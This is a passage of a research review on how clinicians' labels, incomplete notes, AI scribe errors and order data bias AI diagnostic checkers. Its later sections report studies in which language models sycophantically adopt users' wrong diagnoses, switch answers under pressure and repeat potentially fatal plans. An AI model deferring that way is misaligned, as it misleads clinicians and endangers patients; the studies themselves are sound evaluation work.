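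In the same experiment, distortion towards the leading diagnosis and distortion against the trailing one were about equal, at 0.71 and 0.63 points, and each fell just short of statistical significance. The overall distortion was clear on the single scale. Doctors therefore probably do distort new facts towards the diagnosis they favour, but there is much less support for the claim that they do so mainly by underrating the evidence for the alternative. Nurek and Kostopoulou add that doctors in practice may never stop to rate a fact at all.

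Misjudging the importance of a finding does less harm to an AI model's advice than misreporting it, provided that the doctor writes the finding down. If he records that one calf is swollen but dismisses it, the model can still give the swelling proper weight. It can't do so if he leaves the swelling out because he thinks it too trivial to mention.

### Colleagues inherit the label too

Ly and colleagues found that emergency physicians tested less for pulmonary embolism when the triage nurse had mentioned heart failure, even though the physicians could examine the patient themselves, which an AI that works from notes can't do. Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same physician, so the difference can't simply be due to some doctors being more cautious than others.

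The label was also associated with later diagnosis. About the same share of each group had an embolism within 30 days, but after adjustment, physicians diagnosed one during the emergency visit in 0.08% of labelled visits and 0.23% of the rest. These percentages are based on very few patients. Before adjustment, the figure for labelled visits was 0.05%, or about two patients out of some 4,400. Ly and colleagues also don't know whether the delay harmed anyone.

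The researchers suggest giving physicians the patient's symptoms rather than a diagnosis. A JournalFeed commentary on the study disagrees, arguing that the problem is how physicians respond to the triage information, not that the nurse provides it. The commentary also notes that some of the tests counted as embolism tests have other uses. The mention of heart failure did carry some information, since 43.6% of patients whose visit reason included it had a previous admission for a flare-up, compared with 25.5% of the others.

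A referral letter can also pass on a suspicion. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022), Dutch medical interns diagnosed six fictional patients from a general practitioner's letters. Two letters suggested the correct diagnosis, two suggested a plausible wrong one, and two gave only the main complaint. Among the 39 interns in the main analysis, the average accuracy score was 0.57 with a correct suggestion, 0.51 with a wrong one and 0.46 with none. These differences could easily be due to chance. The interns' confidence and the time they took didn't differ significantly either. They did consider fewer alternatives when the letter suggested a diagnosis, with an average of 1.52 if it was correct and 1.42 if it was wrong, compared with 1.85 when there was no suggestion.

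This is evidence against the idea that a wrong label always misleads the next reader. Staal and colleagues think that interns may reason more deliberately than experienced doctors and so notice when a letter's details don't fit its suggestion. The ECG study suggests the opposite, since a misleading history affected students more than cardiologists. The interns' results also varied widely by case. For a woman with a twisted ovary, 6 of 12 interns were right when the letter suggested that diagnosis, 2 of 15 when it suggested appendicitis, and 2 of 12 when it suggested nothing. With so few answers per case, the study could have missed a moderate effect on accuracy. A shorter list of alternatives may matter later even if the first answer is right, because doctors can more easily return to a diagnosis they have already considered.

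### An ideal checker or a colleague?

It may seem unfair to criticize an AI for adopting a suggested diagnosis if human readers do the same. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012) provides a rough human baseline. In the study, 38 Dutch residents read eight written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis, and had 75 seconds to agree or disagree. Half of the suggestions were wrong. The residents accepted about 80% of the correct suggestions and, judging by their mean scores, about 41% of the wrong ones, though the article's discussion gives the second figure as 52%. Whether they had just seen a run of good suggestions or a run of bad ones made no significant difference.

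Before the experiment, 15 similar doctors had diagnosed the same cases with no suggestion, also in 75 seconds. They got 82% right on the four cases that were later given a wrong label. Judging by their scores, the residents who saw the wrong label rejected it only 59% of the time, even though rejecting a wrong diagnosis should be easier than finding the right one. The two groups were different people doing different tasks, so the gap of 23 percentage points is only suggestive. But both groups read the same case descriptions, so the gap gives some idea of how much a wrong label can reduce a human checker's accuracy.

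If an AI given the same wrong labels made the right diagnosis in 60% of cases, it would be at least as good as those residents. A hospital that would otherwise ask a busy colleague to glance over the note, or ask nobody, would have a reason to use it. But if the same AI got 90% right without labels, and the hospital had counted on it to catch 90% of its doctors' mistakes, the hospital would greatly overestimate its own safety. Comparing the AI with the colleague is the right way to decide whether it is worth using, but any claim that its errors are independent of the doctors' has to meet the stricter standard.

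Even a comparison with a colleague makes the AI look better than it should if the colleague may only read the note, because on a real ward he could also look at the patient's legs.

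## What does the medical record leave out?

A doctor has usually settled on a diagnosis before writing the note that an AI will check. Most general practitioners write their notes at the end of the consultation, often after the patient has left, according to *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?* (Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney, 2021).

A doctor can write a selective or distorted record without meaning to mislead anyone. A doctor writing from memory may recall only what seemed important. People also tend to reshape the facts to support a decision they have already made. In a 1980 experiment that Kostopoulou and colleagues describe, Arkes and Harkness found that people wrongly believed they had already seen symptoms that fitted the diagnosis. A GP who thinks somebody may later challenge the diagnosis also has a reason to record the findings that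 justify it.

### Notes that fit the diagnosis

Kostopoulou and colleagues looked for this pattern in the notes of 34 UK GPs who each saw 12 actors playing patients, 408 consultations in all. Each actor had a script of 34 to 56 facts to give if asked, and only one diagnosis fitted the whole script. The researchers therefore knew everything a GP could have found out.

The GPs used their usual record system with six of the actors. On another day, they used a diagnostic tool built into that system with the other six. The tool, which also improved their diagnoses, suggested possible diagnoses at the start of the visit and listed symptoms and signs for each. When a GP marked a symptom or sign as present or absent, the tool recorded it as a code, a standard term that computers can process. Entering a code in an ordinary system takes about 30 seconds, so GPs may not bother unless they think a symptom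 matters.

Five other GPs then judged which facts in each script a doctor might reasonably ask about when considering each diagnosis the participants had given. The researchers counted a fact as related to a diagnosis if at least three of the five agreed. With the ordinary record, 71% of the items in a GP's notes related to that GP's own final diagnosis, right or wrong, compared with 63% with the tool. In over 60% of the ordinary consultations, every coded item related to the diagnosis, but most of those consultations had no codes or only one. GPs recorded an average of 15.7 items with the tool and 12.2 with the ordinary record, and only about a third of the extra items related to the final diagnosis.

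Kostopoulou and colleagues conclude that cognitive bias led the GPs to record facts selectively. Their results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. The researchers compared the notes with the scripts, not with what each GP had learned from the actor. A GP who suspects heart failure may ask about swollen ankles and never ask about pain on breathing in, in which case the note accurately records a narrow conversation. A GP who reaches the right diagnosis for good reasons will also write down mostly facts that bear on it, and nobody knows what percentage to expect from an unbiased note. The drop from 71% to 63% with the tool is better evidence, but the tool showed GPs the signs of other diagnoses with a box to tick for each, so some rise in unrelated entries was almost inevitable. Every GP also used the ordinary system first, so the order may have contributed to the drop.

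A symptom may be missing from a GP's note because the GP never asked about it, or because the GP heard about it and left it out. An AI gets the same note in both cases. A recording of the visit could supply the missing symptom only if the patient had mentioned it.

Kostopoulou and colleagues argue that the case for a focused note assumes the diagnosis is correct. Some doctors would defend such a note because it is shorter and leaves out symptoms that the first doctor has already considered and dismissed. A note about crackles and ankles is suitably concise if the breathless woman has heart failure, but if she has a clot, it lacks what a second reader would need to suspect one. A colleague who takes over her care when the diuretic fails would need the same information.

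### Notes checked against recordings

For *How accurate is the medical record?* (2020), Saul Weiner and colleagues had trained actors visit 36 physicians unannounced and secretly record the consultations. According to a summary in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024), by Michael Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, the notes from 105 visits omitted 455 findings and included 181 false ones. Those averages, about four omissions and nearly two false findings per visit, are more informative than the 2020 study's often-quoted figure that about 90% of notes contain an error. The 90% figure counts a note with one trivial slip the same as a note that misses the main symptom.

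Michael Weiner and colleagues filmed 49 visits by real patients to 11 clinicians at US Veterans Affairs clinics, with everyone's consent, and compared the transcripts with the notes. When the clinician had brought up a psychosocial issue, 92% of notes covered it, compared with 45% when the patient had brought it up. For biomedical issues, the figures were 49% and 31%.

This study is small, and it lists several innocent reasons for leaving an issue out, such as forgetting it, believing someone had already dealt with it, or prioritizing something more urgent. But the pattern is bad for an AI checker, because clinicians' questions tend to follow from what they already suspect, and a remark that the patient volunteers is more likely to point to something else. If the breathless woman mentions, unprompted, that it hurts to breathe in, that is the kind of information these notes most often left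 out.

Nurses' records have similar gaps. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, cite a study of home healthcare in which nurses didn't record about half of the patient problems that came up in conversation. Sometimes the nurses left a problem out because they thought it wasn't severe enough or fell outside their job.

### Text that nobody observed

Notes also contain findings that nobody made. In Michael Weiner and colleagues' study, nearly half of the notes referred to information or observations that the reviewers couldn't find in the transcript. The researchers suspect templates, which can fill a note with standard text, including physical examination results. The clinician then has to remove whatever doesn't apply.

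*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (2019) examined the same question in the emergency department. Observers followed nine physicians through 180 encounters and compared what the physicians asked and examined with what they later wrote. UCLA Health reported the main result under the title *Half of content in physicians' notes may be inaccurate, study finds*. The true share may be lower, since the observers weren't physicians and may have missed part of an examination.

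According to AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, doctors also copy and paste earlier notes with minor changes, under pressure from documentation rules that determine payment. AHRQ gives no figures for how often this happens or how many errors it spreads. If three doctors copy "heart failure exacerbation" from a fourth, the record appears to contain four opinions when it contains one, and a model may count all four. AHRQ also points out that no diagnostic code exists for "I don't know". A doctor who is unsure may have to enter a provisional diagnosis, and the next reader may not realize it was uncertain.

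### Notes written by AI

An AI scribe listens to the consultation and drafts a note for the clinician to correct, so it might preserve remarks that the doctor would have left out. Topaz and colleagues estimate that about 30% of physician practices use such tools.

There is some evidence that AI scribes write more complete notes than busy clinicians do. An outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), compared 18 AI notes with clinicians' own notes of the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5, against 3.94) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83).

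AI scribes compare less favorably with people who work from a recording and have no other task. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared notes that an AI scribe and physicians wrote from the same recordings of 97 real visits, made in October 2024. Reviewers who didn't know who had written each note found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. They rated the AI notes as more thorough but less accurate, and preferred them slightly more often. All five authors list an affiliation with Suki, the company that makes the scribe.

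Ashok Reddy and colleagues used recordings of five simulated visits to compare 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers (UW Medicine, 2026). The AI notes scored lower on all five visits (HealthDay, 2026). Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one both speakers wore masks.

AI scribes' most common error is omission. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025) reports 127 errors in 31 of 44 draft notes from two products, and 88 of the errors were omissions. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at a Californian health system rated 356 AI drafts of notes on their own visits. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts and made-up content in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could cause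 serious harm if left uncorrected. One such draft left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

Taylor and colleagues asked each physician whether the draft left out anything that he or she would have included. If the scribe dropped a remark that the physician would also have dropped, the survey did not count it as an omission. The figures therefore measure how closely the scribe's selection matches the physician's, which makes them limited evidence of independence. An independent checker would benefit most from the places where the two selections differ.

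AI scribes can also pass on errors that someone else made during the conversation. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient, in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. Two AI scribes repeated 11 and 12 of these in their notes. They repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in interpreting the clinician's. One scribe sometimes recovered the correct information from the original Spanish, including a mother's mention of wheezing that the interpreter had left out.

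In one scene, the clinician asked about black stools or bright-red blood, but the interpreter asked the patient only about the blood. The patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient had denied black stools as well, so any later reader would see a clear negative answer about a symptom the interpreter had left out.

Other mistakes come from the scribe itself. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation from a study by Sebastian Fox and colleagues, in which a clinician proposed a thumb splint, then changed to a wrist brace. One scribe recorded that the thumb splint had been applied. Gefen's *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (2026) reports on a real patient whose record included psychedelic mushrooms she had never taken.

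Such mistakes don't originate with the clinician, and a clinician who was in the room is well placed to spot them, but only by reading the draft. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged, though some of those notes presumably needed no changes. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 AI scribe products are in use in England and that none is regulated as a medical device.

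A fuller note doesn't guarantee better care, either. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* found more psychiatric symptoms in AI-written notes than in other notes. Yet visits with an AI scribe had 17% lower odds of a referral, a new diagnosis or an antidepressant prescription than visits without a scribe in the same period. The study was retrospective, so the scribe may not have caused the difference.

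Adding a camera may help with some tasks. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), a scribe with video recorded simulated medication histories and got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, only 10 of them by omission. But with or without a camera, a scribe also picks up the doctor's opinion. If the doctor tells the woman that this sounds like her heart failure again, the diagnosis will probably appear in the note. Rabotin and colleagues suggest that the models may give clinicians' speech more weight than patients', but the researchers have not yet tested this.

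### Predictions that read the doctor's orders

The orders for tests and drugs in a record, like the notes, reveal what the doctor suspects. An emergency physician who orders a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart muscle, is probably worried about a heart attack. A prediction model can learn from the order alone that these patients are at higher risk. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, call this looking over the clinician's shoulder. They cite a finding that a doctor's decision to order a white blood cell count at an unusual time was a stronger sign of risk than an abnormal result. Patients with normal counts taken at unusual times had worse three-year survival than patients with abnormal counts.

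Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well models could predict patients' outcomes from little except clinicians' actions. They trained the models on billing records from 42.9 million US hospital stays between 2013 and 2018. The models received basic details about the patient and hospital and a list of what the hospital charged for on the first day, but no test results, vital signs or notes. The researchers scored them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

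The billing models scored 0.89 at predicting deaths in hospital, compared with 0.95 for published models that used full medical records. They scored 0.71 against 0.77 for readmission within 30 days, and 0.82 against 0.86 for long stays. The comparison is rough because the published models covered two hospitals and the billing models covered 973. It shows that clinicians' actions are enough to predict these outcomes fairly well, but it doesn't prove that the full-record models relied on those actions.

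A doctor's suspicion is often right, so it is reasonable for a model to use it, but a model that scores well for this reason may fail when the suspicion is wrong. The breathless woman's record would show an order for a diuretic and no test for a clot, and a model trained on such orders would classify her as a typical heart failure patient. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition, the result is normal, and the model still rates the patient as high-risk because of the order.

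Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined a model that many US hospitals were already using. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The medical records company Epic had built a model to warn of it, and the model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they suspect an infection. Kamran and colleagues applied it to 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from 2018 to 2020, counting its predictions up to three different points:

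| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Also before clinicians ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered blood cultures, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before those orders, the model did no better than guessing. Jenna Wiens, a co-author, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", Becker's Hospital Review reported. Epic replied that other organisations that used the model differently had published evidence of better patient outcomes.

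The missing orders probably don't explain the whole drop. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that never used clinicians' orders, and its score also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Early in a stay, the record holds less information of any kind. Still, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) also found late warnings in two county emergency departments, where the median alert came 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis.

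These results concern the first version of the model. Epic released a second in 2022, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. It fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of recognising sepsis. For the cases the model flagged correctly, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians acted. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists diagnoses, drugs given and procedures among the new version's inputs, so it can presumably still draw on clinicians' decisions, but it seems to depend on them much less than the first version did. More than 100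 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians eventually took a culture and gave antibiotics. Clinicians received the alerts during the study, so some alerts may have prompted the orders that made a patient count as a case. The results are good evidence that the second version can warn of sepsis before clinicians act on it. They can't show whether it catches sepsis that clinicians never recognise, because an alert for such a patient would have counted as a false alarm.

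## What does a model do when told what the clinician thinks?

The first Epic sepsis model could pick up doctors' suspicions only from what they ordered, but an LLM often receives them in words. Suppose the breathless woman's doctor records her findings correctly but adds "I think this is her heart failure again". The findings still point to a clot, but the model may give them less weight. If it does, the catch rate for errors that are not in the recorded facts (c0) falls.

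The user's beliefs influenced even early chatbots. *Dr LLM, what do I have?* (Kusa, Mosca and Lipani, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 short descriptions of symptoms in a layperson's words. Both models considered the true disease about 80% of the time when the user suggested nothing, and about 90% when the user suggested it. When the user asked about a wrong disease with similar symptoms, GPT-4 considered the true one 68% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so less often.

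*Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?* (Sayin, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) tested three small models on 445 yes-or-no questions about medical research, each accompanied by a simulated physician's answer. When the physician always said "no", which was right 38% of the time, Mistral 7B reached an accuracy of up to 74%, compared with 84% when it was given no physician's answer. Its accuracy also depended on the sample conversations at the start of the prompt. With one set of samples, Mistral was right on 95% of questions when the physician was always wrong, but on only 43% when the physician was always right. A model can correct every mistake on yes-or-no questions by always contradicting the physician. Llama 2 7B had the opposite fault of deferring to the physician, and was right at most 5% of the time when the physician gave a plausible explanation for each wrong answer.

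A test of an AI checker therefore needs to include both correct and incorrect clinician opinions, and to record the model's answer when it is given no opinion.

### Sixty-one hospital cases

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran a test of this kind on 61 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. They used eight models from 2024 and 2025 in 21 configurations, most of which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each configuration answered every case 20 times with the case alone, 20 times with an expert's reasoning added, and 20 times with misleading reasoning added.

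The expert's reasoning was a list of possible diagnoses and next steps taken from the published discussion. For the misleading version, the researchers deleted the true diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced clinician might propose. One patient had pernicious anaemia, in which the body can't absorb vitamin B12. The expert's list included this diagnosis and a recommendation to measure her B12. The misleading version omitted it but kept viral infections, leukaemia and lupus, and its next steps were high-dose steroids, broad-spectrum antibiotics, a full-body CT scan and sending her home with iron tablets. Every prompt that included a clinician's reasoning also had an instruction to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

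Lopez and colleagues mainly counted how often the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in the model's own list, which usually had three to seven entries. Expert reasoning raised this figure by 20.4 percentage points on average, and misleading reasoning lowered it by 5.4. The models differed so much that the averages describe few of them well:

| Model | Case alone | With expert reasoning | With misleading reasoning |
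|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended thinking | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no extended thinking | 74.3% | 94.5% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

In the last column, the clinician has missed the diagnosis every time, so the figures show how often the model caught the miss. They are rather generous, because a diagnosis in sixth place counts as a catch. A hospital that had tested GPT-4o on the cases alone would have expected it to list the missed diagnosis 57% of the time, twice its actual rate. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same test would have predicted the catch rate correctly. By the stricter standard of ranking the correct diagnosis first, misleading reasoning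 significantly hurt 13 of the 21 configurations.

The misleading clinician was also fairly mild, because he only left out the right diagnosis and never argued for a particular wrong one. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o dropped the true diagnosis because the clinician's suggestions filled its list or because it treated the omission as a sign that he had ruled the disease out.

More reasoning reduced the harm from misleading input in some model families. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning, 5.5 at the minimal setting and 1.7 at the highest. The version of Qwen3 80B that reasons before answering lost 3.9 points, compared with 11.7 for the version that doesn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points with no clear pattern, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing at either setting.

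Some models may have been less affected by the clinician's misleading opinion because they had memorized the published answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking showed no drop in score on the 31 cases published before its training data ended, but fell from 66.0% to 58.5% on the 30 later ones. Lopez and colleagues write that no model did significantly better on the older cases, but their table marks the difference after misleading input as significant for all four Sonnet 4.5 settings. Memorization can't explain every result, because GPT-5 at its highest setting lost only half a point on the 39 cases published after its training data ended.

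The researchers had written the misleading lists themselves, so they also gave GPT-4o real clinicians' reasoning from an earlier trial, which compared having the AI answer before or after the clinician. In 25 submissions, the clinician had missed both the diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis in 96% of runs when it worked alone on these cases and in 61% after reading the clinician's reasoning. One of the five cases accounted for nine-tenths of the drop, with the model's success rate falling from 90% to 2%. On three of the other four, it still found the diagnosis every time. A hospital that tested such a model on a few cases could easily miss the problem.

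### When the answer is on the clinician's list

The 20.4-point gain from expert reasoning is harder to interpret than the loss, because the expert's list always contained the answer. A model that copied the clinician's list without using the case would score 100% with the expert and 0% with the misleading clinician. GPT-4o's scores moved a long way towards both of those figures.

Other results also point to copying. In a typical configuration, the model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's in 65.8% of runs before the model was given the expert's list and in 93.5% afterwards. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

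But copying probably doesn't explain the whole gain. All 21 configurations also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often after expert input, which requires choosing among the diagnoses on the list. A model may fail to suggest pernicious anaemia and still recognise that it fits once somebody mentions it, as a doctor might. Lopez and colleagues say that their design can't separate recognition from copying. Researchers could test for the difference by adding to the expert's list a few diagnoses that the case clearly rules out. If a model adopted the correct diagnosis and rejected the added ones, it would be doing more than copying.

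A hospital can learn little from the gain about the model as a safety check, because the clinician in that condition had already thought of the right diagnosis and there was no missed diagnosis to catch.

### Sycophancy, steering or good sense?

Lopez and colleagues measured what they call content steering, in which a model takes up a user's diagnoses or plans beyond what it would have produced alone. They distinguish it from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. They argue that a clinician can see when a model agrees with him but may not notice when it presents his own ideas as its independent analysis.

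Content steering describes a change in the output, whatever the cause. The cause could be sycophancy or sensible reasoning, because a competent colleague's opinion is evidence. Suppose that, from the findings alone, a model gives the breathless woman a 70% chance of a clot and a 30% chance of heart failure. Her doctor then says "heart failure". If doctors like him say this about 80% of patients who have heart failure and 20% of patients who have a clot, his opinion multiplies the odds of heart failure by four, from 3:7 to 12:7, which is a probability of 63%. The model should now favour heart failure, even though that is wrong in her case. If it had started out 95% sure of a clot, the probability of heart failure would rise only to 17%, and it should still favour a clot.

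This calculation assumes that the doctor's opinion reflects information the model doesn't have, such as what he saw at the bedside. If he based it only on the findings in the note, the model would count the same evidence twice.

*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a wrong suggestion lowered models' accuracy more when it was attributed to clinicians than to laypeople. The researchers gave seven models 1,035 cases piece by piece and asked for a diagnosis. They then suggested a wrong one, attributed either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours with no medical training. On the US licensing exam cases, average accuracy was 51.5% after the neighbours' suggestion and 29.8% after the clinicians'. The two messages also differed in other wording, so the researchers ran a control with GPT-5-mini in which they changed only the description of the source. Its accuracy was 71.8% with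 the neighbours and 64.9% with the clinicians.

It makes sense to trust clinicians more than neighbours. But the clinicians in this comparison gave no reasons and were wrong every time, so the results can't show whether the models trusted them too much. When Fang and colleagues instead described a panel of five clinicians who disagreed, accuracy rose with the number who backed the correct diagnosis, as it would for a sensible reasoner.

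*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of sycophancy. Nine models diagnosed 1,391 cases, then a simulated patient insisted over three turns on having a different disease, without adding any symptoms. When that disease was a close alternative to the true one, the models adopted it in 32.1% of conversations on average. The newest models did so less often, with rates of 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In another condition, the patient named a disease that the researchers had made up, so the patient's insistence could hardly be good evidence for it. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted the made-up disease and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 2.8% of the time, but Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025, did so 50% of the time.

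Patients in the study who expressed only mild doubt and named no disease changed the model's leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who argued for a disease. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, usually to one that neither it nor the patient had favoured. So a model can give up a correct diagnosis under pressure without adopting the user's.

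Medical training had mixed effects. MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 27B with extra medical training, changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations about a close alternative, compared with 79.2% for the original. But in Fang and colleagues' exam cases, MedGemma 27B scored 60.3% when the wrong suggestion came from the neighbours and 25.7% when it came from the clinicians. Perhaps medical training makes a model more resistant to patients and more deferential to doctors, though neither study tested this directly.

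To separate sycophancy from reasonable updating, researchers would need opinions that are sometimes right. They could first ask a model how likely each diagnosis is from the case alone. They would then add an opinion from a doctor with a stated track record, say 60%, 75% or 90% correct, and make the opinions correct that often. The doctor would be the user in half of the runs and an absent colleague with the same record in the other half. A model that updates reasonably would follow the better doctors more often, keep its own diagnosis when the findings are decisive, and treat the user and the colleague alike. Any greater agreement with the user than with the colleague would be sycophancy. Researchers could also include the same diagnoses in the prompt without presenting them as anyone's opinion, for example in an alphabetical list of terms. If the model still took them up, it would be echoing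 words in the prompt. Fang and colleagues' control with GPT-5-mini varies the source of the opinion, but not how often the source is right.

### When the user keeps pressing

In a second experiment, Lopez and colleagues had the model commit to one diagnosis. The clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, or for a plausible wrong one if it was right. GPT-4o accepted the correct diagnosis 100% of the time and the wrong one 97% of the time, so its final answer depended almost entirely on the clinician.

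GPT-5 without reasoning accepted 86.4% of the correct arguments and 45.7% of the wrong ones. At its highest reasoning setting, it accepted 26.3% of the correct arguments and 6.2% of the wrong ones. Reasoning made the model less likely to accept bad arguments, but also less likely to accept good ones. Lopez and colleagues suggest treating such a model as a separate second opinion, not as a partner in discussion.

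The effect of giving reasons also varied between models. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician offered five points supporting a wrong one, and 16.5% of the time when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis less often when the clinician gave reasons (42.9%) than when the clinician gave none (73.9%). Lopez and colleagues speculate that Claude may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement and examine an explicit argument more critically.

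Users can also wear a model down without arguing, by suggesting one alternative after another. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, turned multiple-choice medical questions into conversations of this kind. The model first chose between the right answer and one wrong answer. Then the researchers offered the remaining wrong answers one at a time and asked whether it wanted to stick or switch. They scored it like this:

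conviction after T turns = share of all questions on which the model has chosen the right answer at every turn up to T

Small risks compound under this measure. A model with a 10% chance of changing its answer in response to each suggestion would keep its original answer through three suggestions only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Across 17 models, average accuracy on US licensing exam questions was 57.4% when the models received all the options at once and 41.0% when they received them one by one. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell only slightly, from 90.5% to 89.8%. On harder cases from the *JAMA* journals, GPT-5.2 fell from 78.5% to 76.2%, while GPT-4o fell from 69.2% to 52.5%.

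Guo and colleagues then removed the right answer, which made "none of the above" the correct choice. GPT-5.2 kept choosing it through every suggestion on 69.5% of the exam questions, but on only 49.0% of the *JAMA* cases. A model that usually sticks to a correct diagnosis may therefore still accept a wrong one when it has nothing better to propose. This matters for the breathless woman if the note doesn't contain enough to identify the clot. The best answer would then be that heart failure doesn't explain everything, and models seem more likely to abandon that kind of answer.

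In another test, after the model had rejected one wrong option, the researchers offered it either the correct answer or a second wrong one. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 accepted the correct answer 93% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 94% and 53%, and for Qwen 3 32B they were both 47%. Guo and colleagues call this last pattern blind switching, because the model switches equally often whether the suggestion is right or wrong.

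In these tests, the user's suggestions did not change the description of the case. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, let the user's belief affect the description as well. Their simulated patient believed in a wrong diagnosis, stressed the facts that supported it, and mentioned but played down the facts against it. Six older models each talked to this patient for three rounds and then picked one of four answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 64.0% with an unbiased patient to 25.0%, no better than guessing. GPT-4o's fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 72.8% to 65.8%.

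If the models' mistakes had been random, a third of them would have matched the patient's belief. The actual share was 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 81.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zuo and colleagues describe their patient as a stress test, since most real patients hold their views less firmly.

### Harmful plans and the attempts to filter them out

A clinician who tells a model what he thinks will often also tell it what he plans to do. Other clinicians judged that 246 of the next steps in Lopez and colleagues' misleading lists could harm the patient. On average, the 21 model configurations repeated 58.4% of the steps that could cause mild harm, 54.6% of those that could cause moderate harm, 41.0% of those that could cause severe harm and 32.1% of those that could cause death. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps, and Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning repeated 11.1%.

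These percentages count a step as repeated if it appeared in any of 20 runs, so a clinician who asks once would see fewer. They also include steps that a model might have recommended without being told the clinician's view. Gemini 3 Pro proposed at most half a percentage point more of the clinician's harmful steps than it did when given the cases alone, while GPT-4o proposed 34.2 points more. So Gemini 3 Pro would have proposed nearly all of its harmful steps anyway.

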